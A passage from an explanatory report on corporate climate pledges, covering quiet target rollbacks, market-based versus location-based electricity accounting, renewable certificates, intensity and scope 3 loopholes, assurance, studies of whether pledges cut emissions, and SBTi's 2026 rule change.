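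The reader can then compare the old and new versions line by line, checking the measure, level, baseline, coverage and deadline. Searching for a word like "weakened" won't help much, because the companies in Tatlow's examples used "replaced", "revisited" and "adjustment" instead.

A company can also weaken a target by describing it as less binding, which anyone tracking only the number and date would miss. DevelopmentAid reported that JBS, a Brazilian meat company, had recast its 2040 net-zero pledge as "never a promise". That was an early warning, and in July 2026 JBS dropped the target altogether (Best, 2026, *JBS scraps net-zero target in review of emissions goals*).

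Neither step will catch an omitted target if the reader starts with the new report. The reader has to start with a list of every goal the company has ever set and look for an outcome for each one. Counting targets isn't enough, because the total can stay steady while the targets change. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (Straub, Smit and colleagues, 2025) found that the 30 largest food and agriculture companies had 104 climate-related targets in January 2025 and 106 in July, but had removed at least 25 and added at least 29 in between. Their targets also shifted to later dates. The companies dropped ten that were due between 2020 and 2029 and set no new ones for those years, while for 2050 they added 15 and removed three.

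Outsiders can look up some net-zero pledges in an existing record instead of compiling their own lists. In July 2026 the Net Zero Tracker released a history of pledges made by more than 4,000 governments and companies since 2015, which some 700 volunteers helped compile. The first version covers only net-zero targets, so it can't be used to check an interim goal such as Shell's for 2035. The consortium plans to release a tool for tracking changes to corporate commitments in early 2027, according to the Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026).

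The consortium found that some apparent backtracking in its historical data came from new definitions, updated reporting methods or corrections to old records. Straub and colleagues could no longer find net-zero targets for Starbucks or Olam, a food and agriculture company, but acknowledged that the companies might be reframing them. It is sensible to ask a company what happened before recording a target as dropped.

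Companies could make most of this work unnecessary. Tatlow recommends that they open each sustainability report with a one-page summary of their targets and any material changes since the last report. They should also explain in plain language what changed and why, use the same terms for revisions every year, keep old versions of their targets public, and give each change the same visibility as the original announcement. Jones similarly wants every public goal to have a change history. These practices would require little of a company beyond accepting some embarrassment.

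### How common are rollbacks?

Most companies have kept their net-zero targets. Straub and colleagues counted 1,245 large listed companies with net-zero targets in 2025, up from 1,144 the year before, and concluded that rollbacks "remain the exception". The Net Zero Tracker counted 1,246 in 2026, so growth has stopped, but 92% of the governments and companies it follows had kept the same or a similar target status over the year. Even in the US, where political hostility has been strongest, the share of companies with net-zero targets only fell from 52% to 51%, according to Sustainability Online's *64% of the world's largest companies have net-zero targets* (2026). The number of companies with more demanding targets, validated by SBTi, has also grown, passing 10,000 in January (SBTi, 2026).

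These counts mostly show whether a company has a target, but quiet revisions usually change the target's terms. Shell still aims for net zero by 2050, so its status would presumably count as unchanged. The Net Zero Tracker examined the details for the world's 50 largest listed companies and found more of them weakening or dropping emissions targets than strengthening them. Most of the negative changes came after the start of 2024, particularly at financial institutions and oil and gas companies.

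The accounting firm PwC found better results in a wider group of companies. OneStop ESG's *PwC Finds 82% of Companies Hold or Accelerate Climate Targets* reports that 23% had raised their ambitions and 18% had lowered them. The overall direction is reassuring, but nearly one in five is too many to treat as exceptions. PwC's figures cover companies that disclose their targets, so they may miss some that have stopped disclosing theirs.

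Some companies have recently been quite open about retreating from targets. In November 2026 Meta announced that it was reconsidering its 2030 net-zero deadline because of the AI boom, according to eNCA's *Meta says 'reevaluating' 2030 net zero target amid AI buildout* (2026). Meta may still abandon the deadline, but it disclosed that it was reconsidering four years ahead.

Some withdrawals may be good news. Net Zero Tracker's *Companies are not ditching net zero* (2024) argues that major companies were mostly retracting carbon-neutrality claims they couldn't substantiate, and that several were moving from offsets (paying for cuts elsewhere) to cutting their own emissions. Similarly, Straub and colleagues say that some of the short-term targets food companies removed may never have been credible.

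This argument is persuasive for a claim that had no plan behind it, but not for Shell's 2035 target or Volvo's 2030 target, both mentioned in the same article, because each had a number and a date that anyone could check. A company that withdraws an unfounded claim should still announce the withdrawal, since some customers may have bought its products because of the claim.

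## Can a target be met on paper without the change it promised?

A company can influence whether it meets its target without changing the target or baseline, because accounting rules often allow more than one measure of the same emissions. These measures can differ especially widely for purchased electricity (scope 2), which the GHG Protocol's current rules require companies to report in two ways.

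### Two counts of the same electricity

According to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), the location-based method uses the average emissions of the grids where a company operates, while the market-based method is based on what the company has chosen to buy. A factory on a coal-heavy grid can therefore report zero market-based emissions if it buys enough renewable energy certificates. Generators issue one certificate for each megawatt-hour (MWh) of renewable electricity they add to a grid, and can sell it separately from the electricity.

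Suppose half of the furniture maker's 200,000 tonnes of emissions in 2020 came from boilers and lorries, and the other half from 250,000 MWh of electricity on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh. By 2030 nothing has changed at the factories or on the grid, but the company now buys certificates for 150,000 MWh.

| Tonnes | 2020 | 2030, location-based | 2030, market-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers and lorries | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
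| Electricity | 100,000 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | 200,000 | 200,000 | 140,000 |
| Cut since 2020 | – | 0% | 30% |

The company has met its 30% target by one method but made no progress by the other. A stricter calculation would give the uncovered electricity the emissions rate of power that nobody else has claimed, which is usually dirtier than average. At a hypothetical €2 per certificate, keeping the pledge costs the company €300,000 a year. Almost any company could afford that, so keeping the pledge is poor evidence of effort.

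The location-based method has faults too. If power companies replaced coal with wind and the grid average fell to 0.2, the furniture maker's electricity emissions would halve even if it did nothing. If it signed a long contract that allowed a developer to build a new wind farm, the grid average would barely move and the company would get almost no credit. Neither method isolates what the company did, so an outsider needs both figures.

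Among S&P 500 companies, median location-based emissions fell about 39% between 2021 and 2025, while median market-based emissions fell about 59%, according to Jones. The 39% fall is still a large improvement, which Jones attributes to some mix of cleaner grids, more efficient energy use and changes to facilities. The 59% fall also reflects contracts and certificates. The difference of 20 percentage points doesn't precisely measure their effect, because the median company on one measure may not be the median company on the other.

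NVIDIA and T-Mobile reported zero market-based emissions from electricity in 2025, despite substantial location-based emissions. Each could double its electricity use and stay at zero if it bought enough clean power or certificates to match. *How Amazon matched its global energy use with clean power* (Holder, 2026) reports that Amazon's emissions also rose even as it matched its energy use with clean power. These companies may have helped the grid a lot or very little, depending on what they bought.

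### What a certificate changes

In a 2022 study in *Nature Climate Change*, Bjørn, Matthews and colleagues tested how much of companies' reported progress came from certificates. They examined the 2015 to 2019 emissions from purchased energy of 115 companies with targets approved by SBTi. The companies reported a combined cut of 31%, and 89% of them had used certificates to claim reductions.

The researchers then separated the certificates likely to have led to more renewable power from the rest. They gave credit for those that came with a power purchase agreement, in which a company commits to buy electricity and certificates from a particular generator for ten years or more. That guaranteed income can help the generator raise money to build. Certificates sold on their own are usually too cheap, and their prices too uncertain, to affect investment decisions. A company on a dirty European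 grid can buy them from an old Norwegian hydropower plant that would have run anyway.

About two-thirds of the claimed reduction came from certificates that probably made no difference. The real cut was closer to 10%, or 2.5 percentage points a year if spread evenly over the period. The companies had reported almost 8 points a year, and SBTi requires at least 4.2 for a target in line with 1.5°C of warming. The 10% cut came mainly from cleaner grids, and the companies offset some of that gain by using more electricity.

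This division is rough. Some standalone certificates may have helped a struggling generator, and some wind farms with purchase agreements would have found another buyer. These errors have opposite effects on the estimate, so the true cut could be somewhat above or below 10%, but it is unlikely to be anywhere near 31%.

The researchers also estimated that 42% of the future scope 2 cuts companies had pledged would not be real under the same accounting, according to Bloomberg's *Companies’ Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits*. SBTi replied that the issue extended beyond its own work and that the best solution was to revise the accounting rules for everyone. That is reasonable but incomplete, because SBTi still decides which figures count towards the targets it approves.

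A follow-up study found a smaller effect on total emissions but a large effect on how many companies were on track. Bjørn, Lund and Brander (2025), in *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets*, recalculated the emissions of 206 companies under three stricter rules, which covered how close a generator must be, how old it can be and whether the company has a purchase agreement. The companies' combined cut in scope 2 emissions up to 2022 shrank from 21% to 17%, and the share of companies behind on their climate target rose from 28% to 50%.

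The two results are compatible because the first weights companies by their emissions and the second counts each company once. Many companies may have been only just on schedule, so a small correction put them behind. A few companies did better under the stricter rules because they had replaced weak certificates with good ones, an improvement the usual accounting did not count.

### The claim of 8.8% a year

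SBTi's *Progress Report 2021* reported that a typical company with an approved target had cut its scope 1 and 2 emissions by 8.8% a year since setting the target, about twice the required 4.2%. An earlier analysis of 338 companies, reported in UN Global Compact's *330+ target-setting firms reduce emissions by a quarter in five years*, put the rate at 6.4%.

"Typical" here means the median of 272 companies, out of 691 with approved targets. These were the companies for which SBTi could find public figures for both 2020 and the year they joined. The electricity figures were market-based, so they included the kind of certificates that Bjørn and colleagues had discounted. But cutting the 8.8% by two-thirds to correct for this would be wrong, because that figure also covers emissions from companies' own boilers and vehicles.

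The choice of 2020 as the end year also matters. For a company that joined in 2019, the annual rate is the change from 2019 to 2020, when lockdowns began. SBTi acknowledged the pandemic and compared its companies with the countries where most of them were based. In 2020 the companies cut emissions by 12% and the countries by 10%, a much narrower lead than the comparison with 4.2% suggests. SBTi also noted that it had not adjusted for industry or for the possibility that companies already cutting emissions were more likely to join.

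### Accounting rules under revision

The GHG Protocol has proposed stricter rules for claims about renewable electricity use. A company can currently match its electricity use with renewable power generated at any time in the same year and over a wide area, but the proposal would require power from the same hour and the same grid (Fortune, 2026). NRDC's *The Once in a Generation Chance to Fix Corporate Emissions Reporting* gives the example of a factory in Pennsylvania that claims to run at night on Texas solar power generated months earlier.

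Suppose a factory uses 100 MWh by day and 100 MWh by night, and buys certificates for 200 MWh from a solar farm. Under annual matching, it has covered all its electricity and reports zero emissions. Under hourly matching, the extra 100 MWh of daytime solar power can't cover the night shift, so at 0.4 tonnes per MWh the factory reports 40 tonnes.

The proposal would apply hourly matching only to large organisations and would protect some existing long-term contracts, but it still met strong opposition. Insurance Journal's *Apple, Amazon Push Back on Stricter Emissions Reporting Rules* (2026) reported that more than 60 companies, including Apple and Amazon, asked for some of the changes to be optional. The public consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses, most of them from companies, industry groups and consultants. Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* reported that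 only 22% of respondents, and 12% of businesses, strongly favoured hourly matching.

Opponents object to the cost of collecting the data. They also argue that if claims become too hard to earn, companies may buy less clean power, and the grid could end up dirtier under a more accurate rule. Supporters replied in an open letter published by the Clean Air Task Force (2026), an environmental group, that making zero harder to reach was "a strength rather than a defect" because it would make reported progress more credible.

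Hourly matching wouldn't fully answer the objection from Bjørn and colleagues, because an old dam on the right grid could still supply certificates at the right hour. According to University of Edinburgh Business School's *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (2022), Matthew Brander, who worked on both certificate studies, proposed either excluding certificates or allowing only arrangements that lead to new renewable generation. Some respondents to the consultation also wanted to limit claims to newer projects.

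In July 2026 the GHG Protocol's standards board asked for more work on several alternative reporting approaches. The organisation is also merging its corporate rules with those of the International Organization for Standardization. It plans another consultation for the second quarter of 2027 and a final standard for the end of 2028 (GHG Protocol, 2026). Many 2030 targets fall due soon after that, so outsiders should note now which method each target uses.

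SBTi is moving sooner, though hourly matching is optional for now. Wright (2026) reported in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* that SBTi's new standard will require large electricity users to disclose how well their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour. Clean power must also come from the region where the company uses electricity, and the standard treats scope 1 and scope 2 separately, according to Trellis. Separate targets would reveal that the furniture maker used certificates to make up for boilers it never replaced. Companies submitting targets must follow the new standard from February 2028.

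### Growth, prices and other people's emissions

Intensity targets leave a different gap, because a company can meet one by increasing output faster than emissions. After a 30% cut in intensity, total emissions are higher than before if output has grown by more than 43%, or about 3.6% a year over ten years.

If the target uses revenue, the company doesn't even need to sell more. Suppose the furniture maker promises to cut emissions per euro of sales by 30%. It could meet that target by selling 1.5 million chairs, as in the earlier example, or by selling the same number as before while prices rise 3% a year:

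| | 2020 | 2030, more chairs | 2030, higher prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs sold | 1 million | 1.5 million | 1 million |
| Price per chair | €200 | €200 | €269 |
| Total emissions (tonnes) | 200,000 | 210,000 | 188,000 |
| Tonnes per €1,000 of sales | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The company meets its target in both cases, even though emissions rise by 5% in one and fall by 6% in the other. Adjusting revenue for inflation would remove the second route to meeting the target, and publishing total emissions beside the intensity figure would show the effect of the first.

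A company that buys offset credits counts emissions cuts or removals made elsewhere against its own total. If the furniture maker emits 160,000 tonnes and buys credits for 20,000, it can report net emissions of 140,000. The credits can help only if the project they fund would not have gone ahead without them, and either way the factories still emit 160,000 tonnes. The NewClimate Institute, which examines corporate climate plans, lists credits and standalone energy certificates among the methods that obscure what targets mean. The GHG Protocol advises companies that want to start separating these figures to report physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of their climate projects side by side, without subtracting one from another.

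Leaving out scope 3 can make a target even easier to meet. Among the 100 largest listed US companies, 82% disclosed targets for scopes 1 and 2 in 2025, but only 45% had one for scope 3, according to Jones. If the furniture maker sells its lorries and hires a haulier, the emissions from the same deliveries move from scope 1 to scope 3, and the company appears to have cut emissions unless it recalculates its baseline.

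Including scope 3 doesn't always help, because the estimates can be too crude to reflect a real improvement. One common method multiplies what a company spends on a type of product by an average emissions factor. If the furniture maker pays 10% more for steel with half the usual emissions, its estimated emissions from steel rise by 10%. The NewClimate Institute notes that under this method a company can lower its estimate only by spending less. Sustainability Online's *Why corporate definitions of Scope 3 emissions differ* (2026) points out that even companies with similar operations can report different scope 3 totals.

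The grade can also depend on which version of the emission factors a company uses. New factors for transport put eBay off track for its 2030 goal. It later reissued its 2024 report with the earlier factors, explaining in a footnote that this made comparison with previous years easier, though it could have printed both results.

The NewClimate Institute suggests supplementing emissions targets with direct measures of the changes an industry needs. A carmaker could report what share of its sales are zero-emission vehicles, and a clothing company could report how far its suppliers have switched to electric equipment. Companies would find it harder to satisfy such measures by buying certificates or raising prices, but they would still have to agree on definitions of terms such as "near-zero-emission steel".

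### What companies leave out of their reports

A company that reports several measures can emphasize the best one or omit a target. Of the 691 larger companies in SBTi's 2021 review, only 46% had reported fully on all their targets. Another 26% had usable figures for at least one target, and SBTi found no comparable progress data for about 28%. That last share was 13% a year earlier, when far fewer companies had approved targets. All these companies had agreed to report progress every year, so selective disclosure isn't confined to companies with vague goals.

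SBTi said that 76% of the companies that did report were on a promising trajectory, but its test was far more lenient than "promising" suggests. It divided the share of time remaining by the share of work remaining, and treated a score of 0.5 or more as a good sign. A company exactly on schedule scores 1, while one that has used half its time and made no progress scores 0.5 and still passes. With 80% of the time gone, a company needs to have done only 60% of the work to pass. SBTi excluded targets that companies had already completed; including them would have raised the 76%.

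Selective reporting may become more common. Jones's polling suggests that few companies are abandoning climate work outright, but many are becoming choosier about what they say in public. Some expect to publish more detail, while others plan to disclose little more than the law requires.

### What assurance covers

More than half of S&P 500 companies had outside assurance for their scope 3 data in 2024, and seven in ten had it for scopes 1 and 2. Assurance is likely to spread, since California now requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to disclose their emissions and is phasing in a requirement to have those disclosures assured.

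Assurance can be limited or reasonable. For limited assurance, a reviewer mainly questions staff, compares the figures with those of other years and follows up anything odd. The reviewer then states that they found nothing to suggest the figures are materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the reviewer does much more testing, such as checking the company's controls and tracing totals back to fuel invoices and meter readings, and then states that the company prepared the figures properly in all material respects. Reasonable assurance is closer to a financial audit and costs more, so a reader should check which kind a company bought.

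Even reasonable assurance covers only whether the company followed its stated method. In the electricity example, a reviewer could correctly approve both the location-based total of 200,000 tonnes and the market-based total of 140,000, because the rules allow both. As Jones explains, assurance doesn't mean that emissions are falling, that anyone has funded the plan or that the target is achievable. A company can have accurate emissions data even if it is halfway to its deadline and has made no cuts and set aside no money.

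The reviewer's statement normally lists the figures it covers. If it covers total emissions but not the company's claim to be "on track", the company is still grading its own progress.

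## Does making a pledge change what a company does?

A company can meet its target with real cuts that it would have made anyway. Its figures would be accurate and its grade fair, but the pledge would have changed nothing. To measure a pledge's effect, researchers have to estimate what the company would have done without it.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

The obvious approach is to compare companies that have pledged with companies that haven't. Bolton and Kacperczyk (2021) did this in *Firm Commitments* with data on 17,385 listed companies, of which 1,957 had reported a target to CDP and 455 had signed up to SBTi. The table shows, for each comparison, how far pledging companies' scope 1 emissions in the following year differed from those of other companies. "Unclear" means the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

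| Comparison | Target reported to CDP | Commitment to SBTi |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in the same country with similar size and finances | 54% higher | 16% lower |
| The same, but within one industry | 2% lower (unclear) | 16% lower |
| Each company against its own record | 1% lower (unclear) | 3% lower (unclear) |

The 54% gap nearly disappears within industries, probably because companies in low-emission industries often don't set a target. The SBTi figures better show how such comparisons can mislead. A company could truthfully advertise that SBTi members emit 16% less than others in their industry, but the difference shrank to 3% when the researchers compared each company with its own record. Most of the 16% gap seems to come from differences between companies that join and companies that don't.

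Researchers call this selection. Bolton and Kacperczyk found that companies with lower emissions than others in their industry were more likely to pledge. Within individual companies over time, a large rise in scope 1 emissions (one standard deviation) was associated with a 25% lower likelihood of having a CDP target. Companies were also more likely to pledge if they were large, had more women on the board, or belonged to an industry where many others had already pledged. Any of these traits could be associated with lower emissions for reasons unrelated to the pledge.

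Dietz and Hastreiter found that companies that manage climate issues better are also more likely to pledge. They scored companies on 13 climate-management practices, such as putting a board member in charge of climate policy. Among companies in the same sector, each additional practice was associated with a 2.7 percentage point higher chance of announcing a net-zero target the next year.

Their emissions result seems to contradict Bolton and Kacperczyk's, because within sectors the companies with higher total emissions were more likely to pledge. But that calculation held emissions per unit of revenue constant. If two companies emit the same amount per unit of revenue, the one with higher total emissions has higher sales, so the result may mostly reflect size. The two studies also cover different pledges. One looks at any CDP or SBTi target up to 2019, and the other looks at long-term net-zero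 targets among large companies in high-emitting industries.

An investor who only wants to know which companies are likely to cut emissions doesn't need to worry about selection. In the payoff example, a pledge was informative when companies with high costs did not make one. But selection is a problem for a campaigner who hopes to reduce emissions by persuading more companies to pledge, because those companies may not behave like the ones that volunteered.

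### Comparing changes instead of levels

Researchers often deal with selection using difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time. Suppose the furniture maker emits 200,000 tonnes in the year it pledges, while a rival that makes no pledge emits 180,000. Two years later, the furniture maker emits 180,000 tonnes and the rival 171,000.

The furniture maker's emissions have fallen by 10%, but its rival's fell by 5% without a pledge, perhaps because the grid got cleaner. Subtracting the rival's fall leaves 5 percentage points as the estimated effect of the pledge. Comparing only their current emissions would make the pledge look useless, because the furniture maker still emits 5% more than its rival.

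This method works only if both companies' emissions would have fallen at the same rate had neither pledged. If the furniture maker had ordered new boilers before anyone suggested a pledge, researchers would wrongly credit the pledge with the cut in emissions. They can check whether the two groups' emissions moved in parallel before the pledges, and they can choose comparison companies that resemble the pledging ones. They still can't rule out a hidden difference, such as a new chief executive who wanted both the boilers and the pledge. The method gives better evidence of cause than a correlation, but weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.

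### What happens after a net-zero pledge

Dietz and Hastreiter applied this method to the companies that the Transition Pathway Initiative assesses. In the April 2026 draft of their paper, the number of companies with long-term net-zero commitments rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024, or 63% of those with data. In the January draft, the counts were 34 and 1,276. Because companies pledged in different years, the researchers could compare those that had pledged with similar ones that had not yet done so.

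To find similar companies, the researchers estimated each company's probability of pledging from its market value, emissions, emissions intensity, climate management, region and sector. They paired companies with nearly equal probabilities. Before matching, the pledging companies' emissions were typically about 36% higher than the others', and their scores for demanding management practices were about 50% higher. After matching, both gaps had almost closed. The matched sample in the April version has 906 companies.

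The main emissions data came from Trucost, a commercial provider that combines companies' reported figures with its own estimates for companies that don't report. The data cover scope 1, scope 2 and supplier emissions for about 1,600 companies from 2015 to 2023. Before the pledges, the matched groups' emissions moved in parallel, as the method requires. Afterwards, the pledging companies' emissions were generally somewhat lower than the comparison group's, most noticeably two to three years after the announcement. But the 95% confidence intervals included zero in every year, so the results are consistent with either a modest cut or no cut.

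A modest effect would have been hard to detect in this study. Across the Trucost sample, emissions fell by about 7% on average between 2019 and 2023, but individual companies' changes varied so much that one standard deviation was a factor of nearly 1.8. As a rough guide, a simple comparison of two groups of 450 such companies would have a margin of error of 7 or 8 percentage points either way. Even if pledging had doubled the average cut, the researchers might not have detected the difference.

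Dietz and Hastreiter also used the Transition Pathway Initiative's figures for about 200 of the largest companies in industries such as steel, electricity, and oil and gas. These measure emissions per unit of physical output, such as a tonne of steel, so price rises can't distort them. With these figures, the estimated fall in emissions after a pledge was larger but still imprecise. There were too few companies to match those that pledged with similar ones that didn't, so more of the result may reflect which companies chose to pledge.

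Some of the emissions findings changed between the two drafts. In January, companies that pledged in 2020 showed statistically significant cuts in the Trucost data, which suggested that early adopters were more committed or had had more time. In April, with revised pledge data and a different matched sample, Dietz and Hastreiter no longer found a significant effect for that group. In the smaller dataset, the clearest falls were among the only seven companies that pledged in 2019 in the January draft, but among those that pledged in 2021 and 2022 in the April draft. Neither pattern is a safe basis for conclusions. The overall finding of no large, immediate cut appeared in both drafts.

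### Changes in management

Companies can change how they make decisions sooner than they can replace a steelworks, so the researchers also looked at climate management. Their data, which the index provider FTSE Russell had collected from public documents, covered about 1,400 companies from 2019 to 2023. They left out practices directly related to setting targets, since making a pledge would automatically improve a company's score on them.

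Companies that had pledged did no better than their matched counterparts on a simple count of the 13 practices, and by the third year they had lost ground to them on a five-step scale of management quality. Dietz and Hastreiter attribute this to other companies catching up on the basics, such as publishing a climate policy or disclosing scope 1 and 2 emissions. The average company in the sample followed 6.5 of the 13 practices in 2019 and added nearly three more by 2023. A company that already had the basics couldn't gain much by that measure.

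When the researchers gave more weight to rare practices, the pledging companies came out ahead, and their lead grew over time. Under the weighting formula, a practice that 10% of companies follow counts about 22 times as much as one that 90% follow. The pledging companies improved most in strategy, which includes planning for different climate scenarios and setting an internal carbon price (a charge that a company applies to emissions in its own investment decisions).

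However, the improvement began the year before the announcement, so the pledge can't have caused all of it. This early improvement appeared mainly among companies that pledged in 2021. The researchers saw no clear sign of it among those that pledged in 2022 or 2023, and had no earlier data for those that pledged in 2020. Dietz and Hastreiter conclude that a net-zero target tends to formalise a change of direction already under way inside the company. That seems a fair reading, although some of the change may be in what companies disclose. A company gets credit for an internal carbon price only if it publishes one, and it might have used one privately for years before that.

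### Short-term targets and science-based targets

Bolton and Kacperczyk found larger effects for targets that companies had reported to CDP or committed to through SBTi, most of which had much earlier deadlines. They paired each pledging company with one of similar market value in the same industry. Relative to the matched companies, the pledging companies' scope 1 emissions one year ahead were about 14% lower after a CDP target and 6% lower after an SBTi commitment.

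The effect didn't last in their data. For emissions three years ahead, the CDP estimate became a rise of about 5%, which was weakly significant, and the SBTi estimate was indistinguishable from zero. Fewer companies had data that far ahead, so the short-term and longer-term results cover slightly different groups.

The 14% figure may also be too high because the researchers didn't match companies on climate management. They could have paired a well-run company that was already preparing cuts with a badly run one of the same size, then attributed the difference to the pledge. When Bolton and Kacperczyk instead compared each company with its own record, they found a difference of only about 1%. The short-term cut may be real, but estimates of its size depend heavily on the method.

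These numbers come from the 2021 draft. In the final version of *Firm Commitments*, published in *Management Science* in 2026, Bolton and Kacperczyk still conclude that pledging companies go on to cut their emissions, but that the effect on emissions across all companies has been small. Dietz and Hastreiter's review of other recent studies of science-based targets is less encouraging about the companies themselves. It describes strong selection in which companies set targets, and limited average effects in the short term. The studies it covers include Salerno and Sampagnaro (2025), which compared early adopters with late ones, and Sun, Jia and Oliva (2025), which combined matching with difference-in-differences.

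Total emissions across all companies are a poor test of whether pledges work. In *Decarbonization Commitments*, a lecture on corporate climate pledges, Kacperczyk (2025) reported that emissions tended to grow faster in years when pledges did, with a correlation of 0.32 between the two yearly growth rates. A correlation of that size over about a dozen years could easily be chance. ECGI, a corporate governance research institute, noted in its review of the lecture that the result isn't causal and that companies that never pledged may have produced much of the growth in emissions.

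Companies can also get a head start on a target by choosing a base year with unusually high emissions. In their 2021 draft, Bolton and Kacperczyk compared emissions in companies' chosen base years with those in the two years before and after. Among the higher emitters, base-year emissions were about 3% above those in the surrounding years. For lower emitters the difference was unclear. If the furniture maker normally emits 194,000 tonnes but picks a year when it emitted 200,000, it can report a 3% cut just by returning to normal. That would be a tenth of a 30% target, but more than half of a 5% target.

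### When a bank keeps its pledge

A pledge can change a company's behaviour without producing the result outsiders hoped for. Kacperczyk and Peydró (2024), in *Carbon emissions and the bank lending channel*, studied companies whose banks had made climate commitments. High emitters that had previously borrowed from those banks received less credit, and the evidence suggested that the banks had reduced the supply. These borrowers took on less debt, invested less and shrank.

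The borrowers' emissions didn't fall afterwards. According to ECGI, the borrowers dropped less profitable projects, not necessarily the most polluting ones, and issued more environmental statements and policies. Kacperczyk and Peydró describe evidence consistent with greenwashing. The banks' commitments had real consequences, but a bank that measured its progress by how much it lent to high emitters would have reported a success while the borrowers' emissions stayed the same.

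### Which targets go with larger cuts?

Even if the average pledge has little effect, some kinds may work better than others. Dietz and Hastreiter report that in early studies, having a target explained little by itself, but demanding targets and absolute targets were more likely to be met or were associated with larger emissions cuts. They cite Ioannou, Li and Serafeim (2016) on the difficulty of carbon targets and their completion, and Dahlmann, Branicki and Brammer (2019) on targets and environmental performance. These are correlations, so the type of target may not be the cause. Companies choose how difficult their targets are, and one with a good plan can choose a harder target.

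Bolton and Kacperczyk's 2021 draft offers some support for the idea that pledges change what companies do. They compared each company with its own record. Promising a cut 30 percentage points deeper was associated with emissions roughly 3% lower the next year, and setting the deadline ten years later with emissions roughly 3% higher. Both associations were weak, and neither was clear for emissions three years ahead.

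Kacperczyk reported that companies with longer-term targets had smaller shortfalls against the pace they had promised, while those with fast-growing sales had larger ones. This is consistent with the finding that later deadlines go with higher emissions, because a company can cut less and still stay closer to a slower schedule. A 50% cut over ten years requires an average of 5 percentage points a year, but over 25 years it requires only 2.

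In a comparison within industries, Bolton and Kacperczyk found that CDP targets were associated with larger emissions cuts at companies that emitted less to begin with. Their estimates imply a cut of about 2% for a typical company and none for one that emits around five times as much. High emitters that did pledge also tended to promise slower cuts and were less likely to strengthen their targets later, even though their cuts would matter most.

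Among companies with net-zero targets, Dietz and Hastreiter found no clear difference in later emissions between those that included scope 3 and those that didn't. The companies that included it also did no better on the demanding management practices. Including scope 3 might seem a sign of a more serious pledge, because the company takes responsibility for emissions it doesn't fully control.

Dietz and Hastreiter cite Freiberg, Grewal and Serafeim's (2021) study of science-based targets as one of the few that consider target characteristics or investment. Investment is useful to measure because spending on new equipment can show up years before emissions fall. But Dietz and Hastreiter say this research provides little direct evidence on whether adopting a target changes how a company manages climate issues.

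The link between difficult targets and delivery is in tension with Jiang and colleagues' finding that ambition did not predict failure among 2020 targets. How companies choose their targets could explain the difference. If every company chose a target that matched its abilities, ambitious and modest targets would fail equally often, but if the most capable companies were also the most ambitious, difficult targets would succeed more often. Neither pattern would show what happens when a company adopts a harder target than it would otherwise have chosen.

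The studies also don't all measure the same thing. A company can miss a hard target and still cut more than it would have under an easy one. Suppose the furniture maker would cut its emissions by 11% under a 10% target and by 25% under a 30% target. The 30% target would save an extra 28,000 tonnes a year, but an outsider who looked only at whether the company met its target would prefer the 10% one.

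## Do outside validators and trackers make pledges more reliable?

Companies can choose easy targets, and outsiders often can't tell. SBTi and the pledge trackers make it harder to present a weak goal as a strong one, but they know much less about whether the company will meet its goal.

### From commitment to approved target

A company can start by publicly committing to set a target, although SBTi doesn't require this. It then counts its emissions and submits a target to SBTi Services, the subsidiary that checks it. If the target meets the criteria, SBTi publishes it. If not, the company gets feedback and can submit again, according to SBTi.

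Until April 2026, companies using SBTi's general rules had to cut scope 1 and 2 emissions by at least 4.2% a year between 2020 and 2030 (Trellis, *After SBTi reset, some wonder if targets are still science-aligned*, 2026). The percentage is based on emissions in the starting year, so the minimum cut is the same number of tonnes every year. The furniture maker, which emitted 200,000 tonnes in 2020, would have had to cut at least 8,400 tonnes a year, or 42% over ten years. It pledged only 30%, or 3% a year, so SBTi would have rejected the pledge.

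The 42% is close to the 43% cut in global emissions by 2030 that the UN's climate science panel recommends for limiting warming to 1.5°C. But a single rate can't reflect how hard cutting emissions is for a particular company, so SBTi has separate pathways for some industries, including steel and cement.

### An easier rule for latecomers

The old rule became very demanding for companies that applied late. A company with a 2025 baseline had to fit the 42% into five years, or 8.4% a year. With a 2026 baseline, the rate was 10.5%. One consultant told Trellis that five to ten of her firm's clients had recently dropped out of the process because of such rates.

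In April 2026 SBTi began spreading the cuts over the time left until net zero. Under the formula in SBTi's technical appendix (SBTi, 2026), scope 1 emissions must fall by 90% by 2050 and scope 2 emissions must reach zero by 2040. From a 2025 baseline, that is 3.6% a year for scope 1 (90% over 25 years) and 6.7% a year for scope 2 (100% over 15 years). A company's required rate depends on its mix of the two, with a minimum of 4.2% a year.

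Suppose a company emits 200,000 tonnes in 2025 and applies for the first time:

| Rule and type of company | Yearly cut | Cut by 2030 | Limit in 2030 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule, any mix | 8.4% | 42% | 116,000 |
| New rule, half fuel and half electricity | 5.1% | 26% | 149,000 |
| New rule, all fuel | 4.2% | 21% | 158,000 |

SBTi (2026) justified the change by saying that the old method had produced "increasingly prohibitive" rates, that the new one had already been through consultation and pilot tests for its next standard, and that companies must still reach net zero by 2050. These are good reasons, since a target can't cut emissions if no company will accept it. But the label now covers different promises. Suppose two identical furniture makers each emitted 200,000 tonnes in 2020 and again in 2025. The one whose target was approved in 2021 can emit up to 116,000 tonnes in 2030,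 while the one that waited until 2026 can emit up to 149,000. Both can describe their targets as aligned with 1.5°C. Pierre-Victor Morales-Aubry of the Carbon Trust, which advises companies on net zero, told Trellis that the label is based on the assumption that warming would stay within 1.5°C if every company set and met such a target, and that this "might no longer be true".

Trellis also criticised SBTi for releasing the change "quietly". SBTi published the appendix on 14 April and emailed companies whose targets were still awaiting approval, but made no general announcement until 29 April. That announcement was clear and gave reasons, so SBTi did better than a company that buries a change on page 49. Still, anyone comparing approved targets now has to check which version of the rules each company used.

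### What approval establishes

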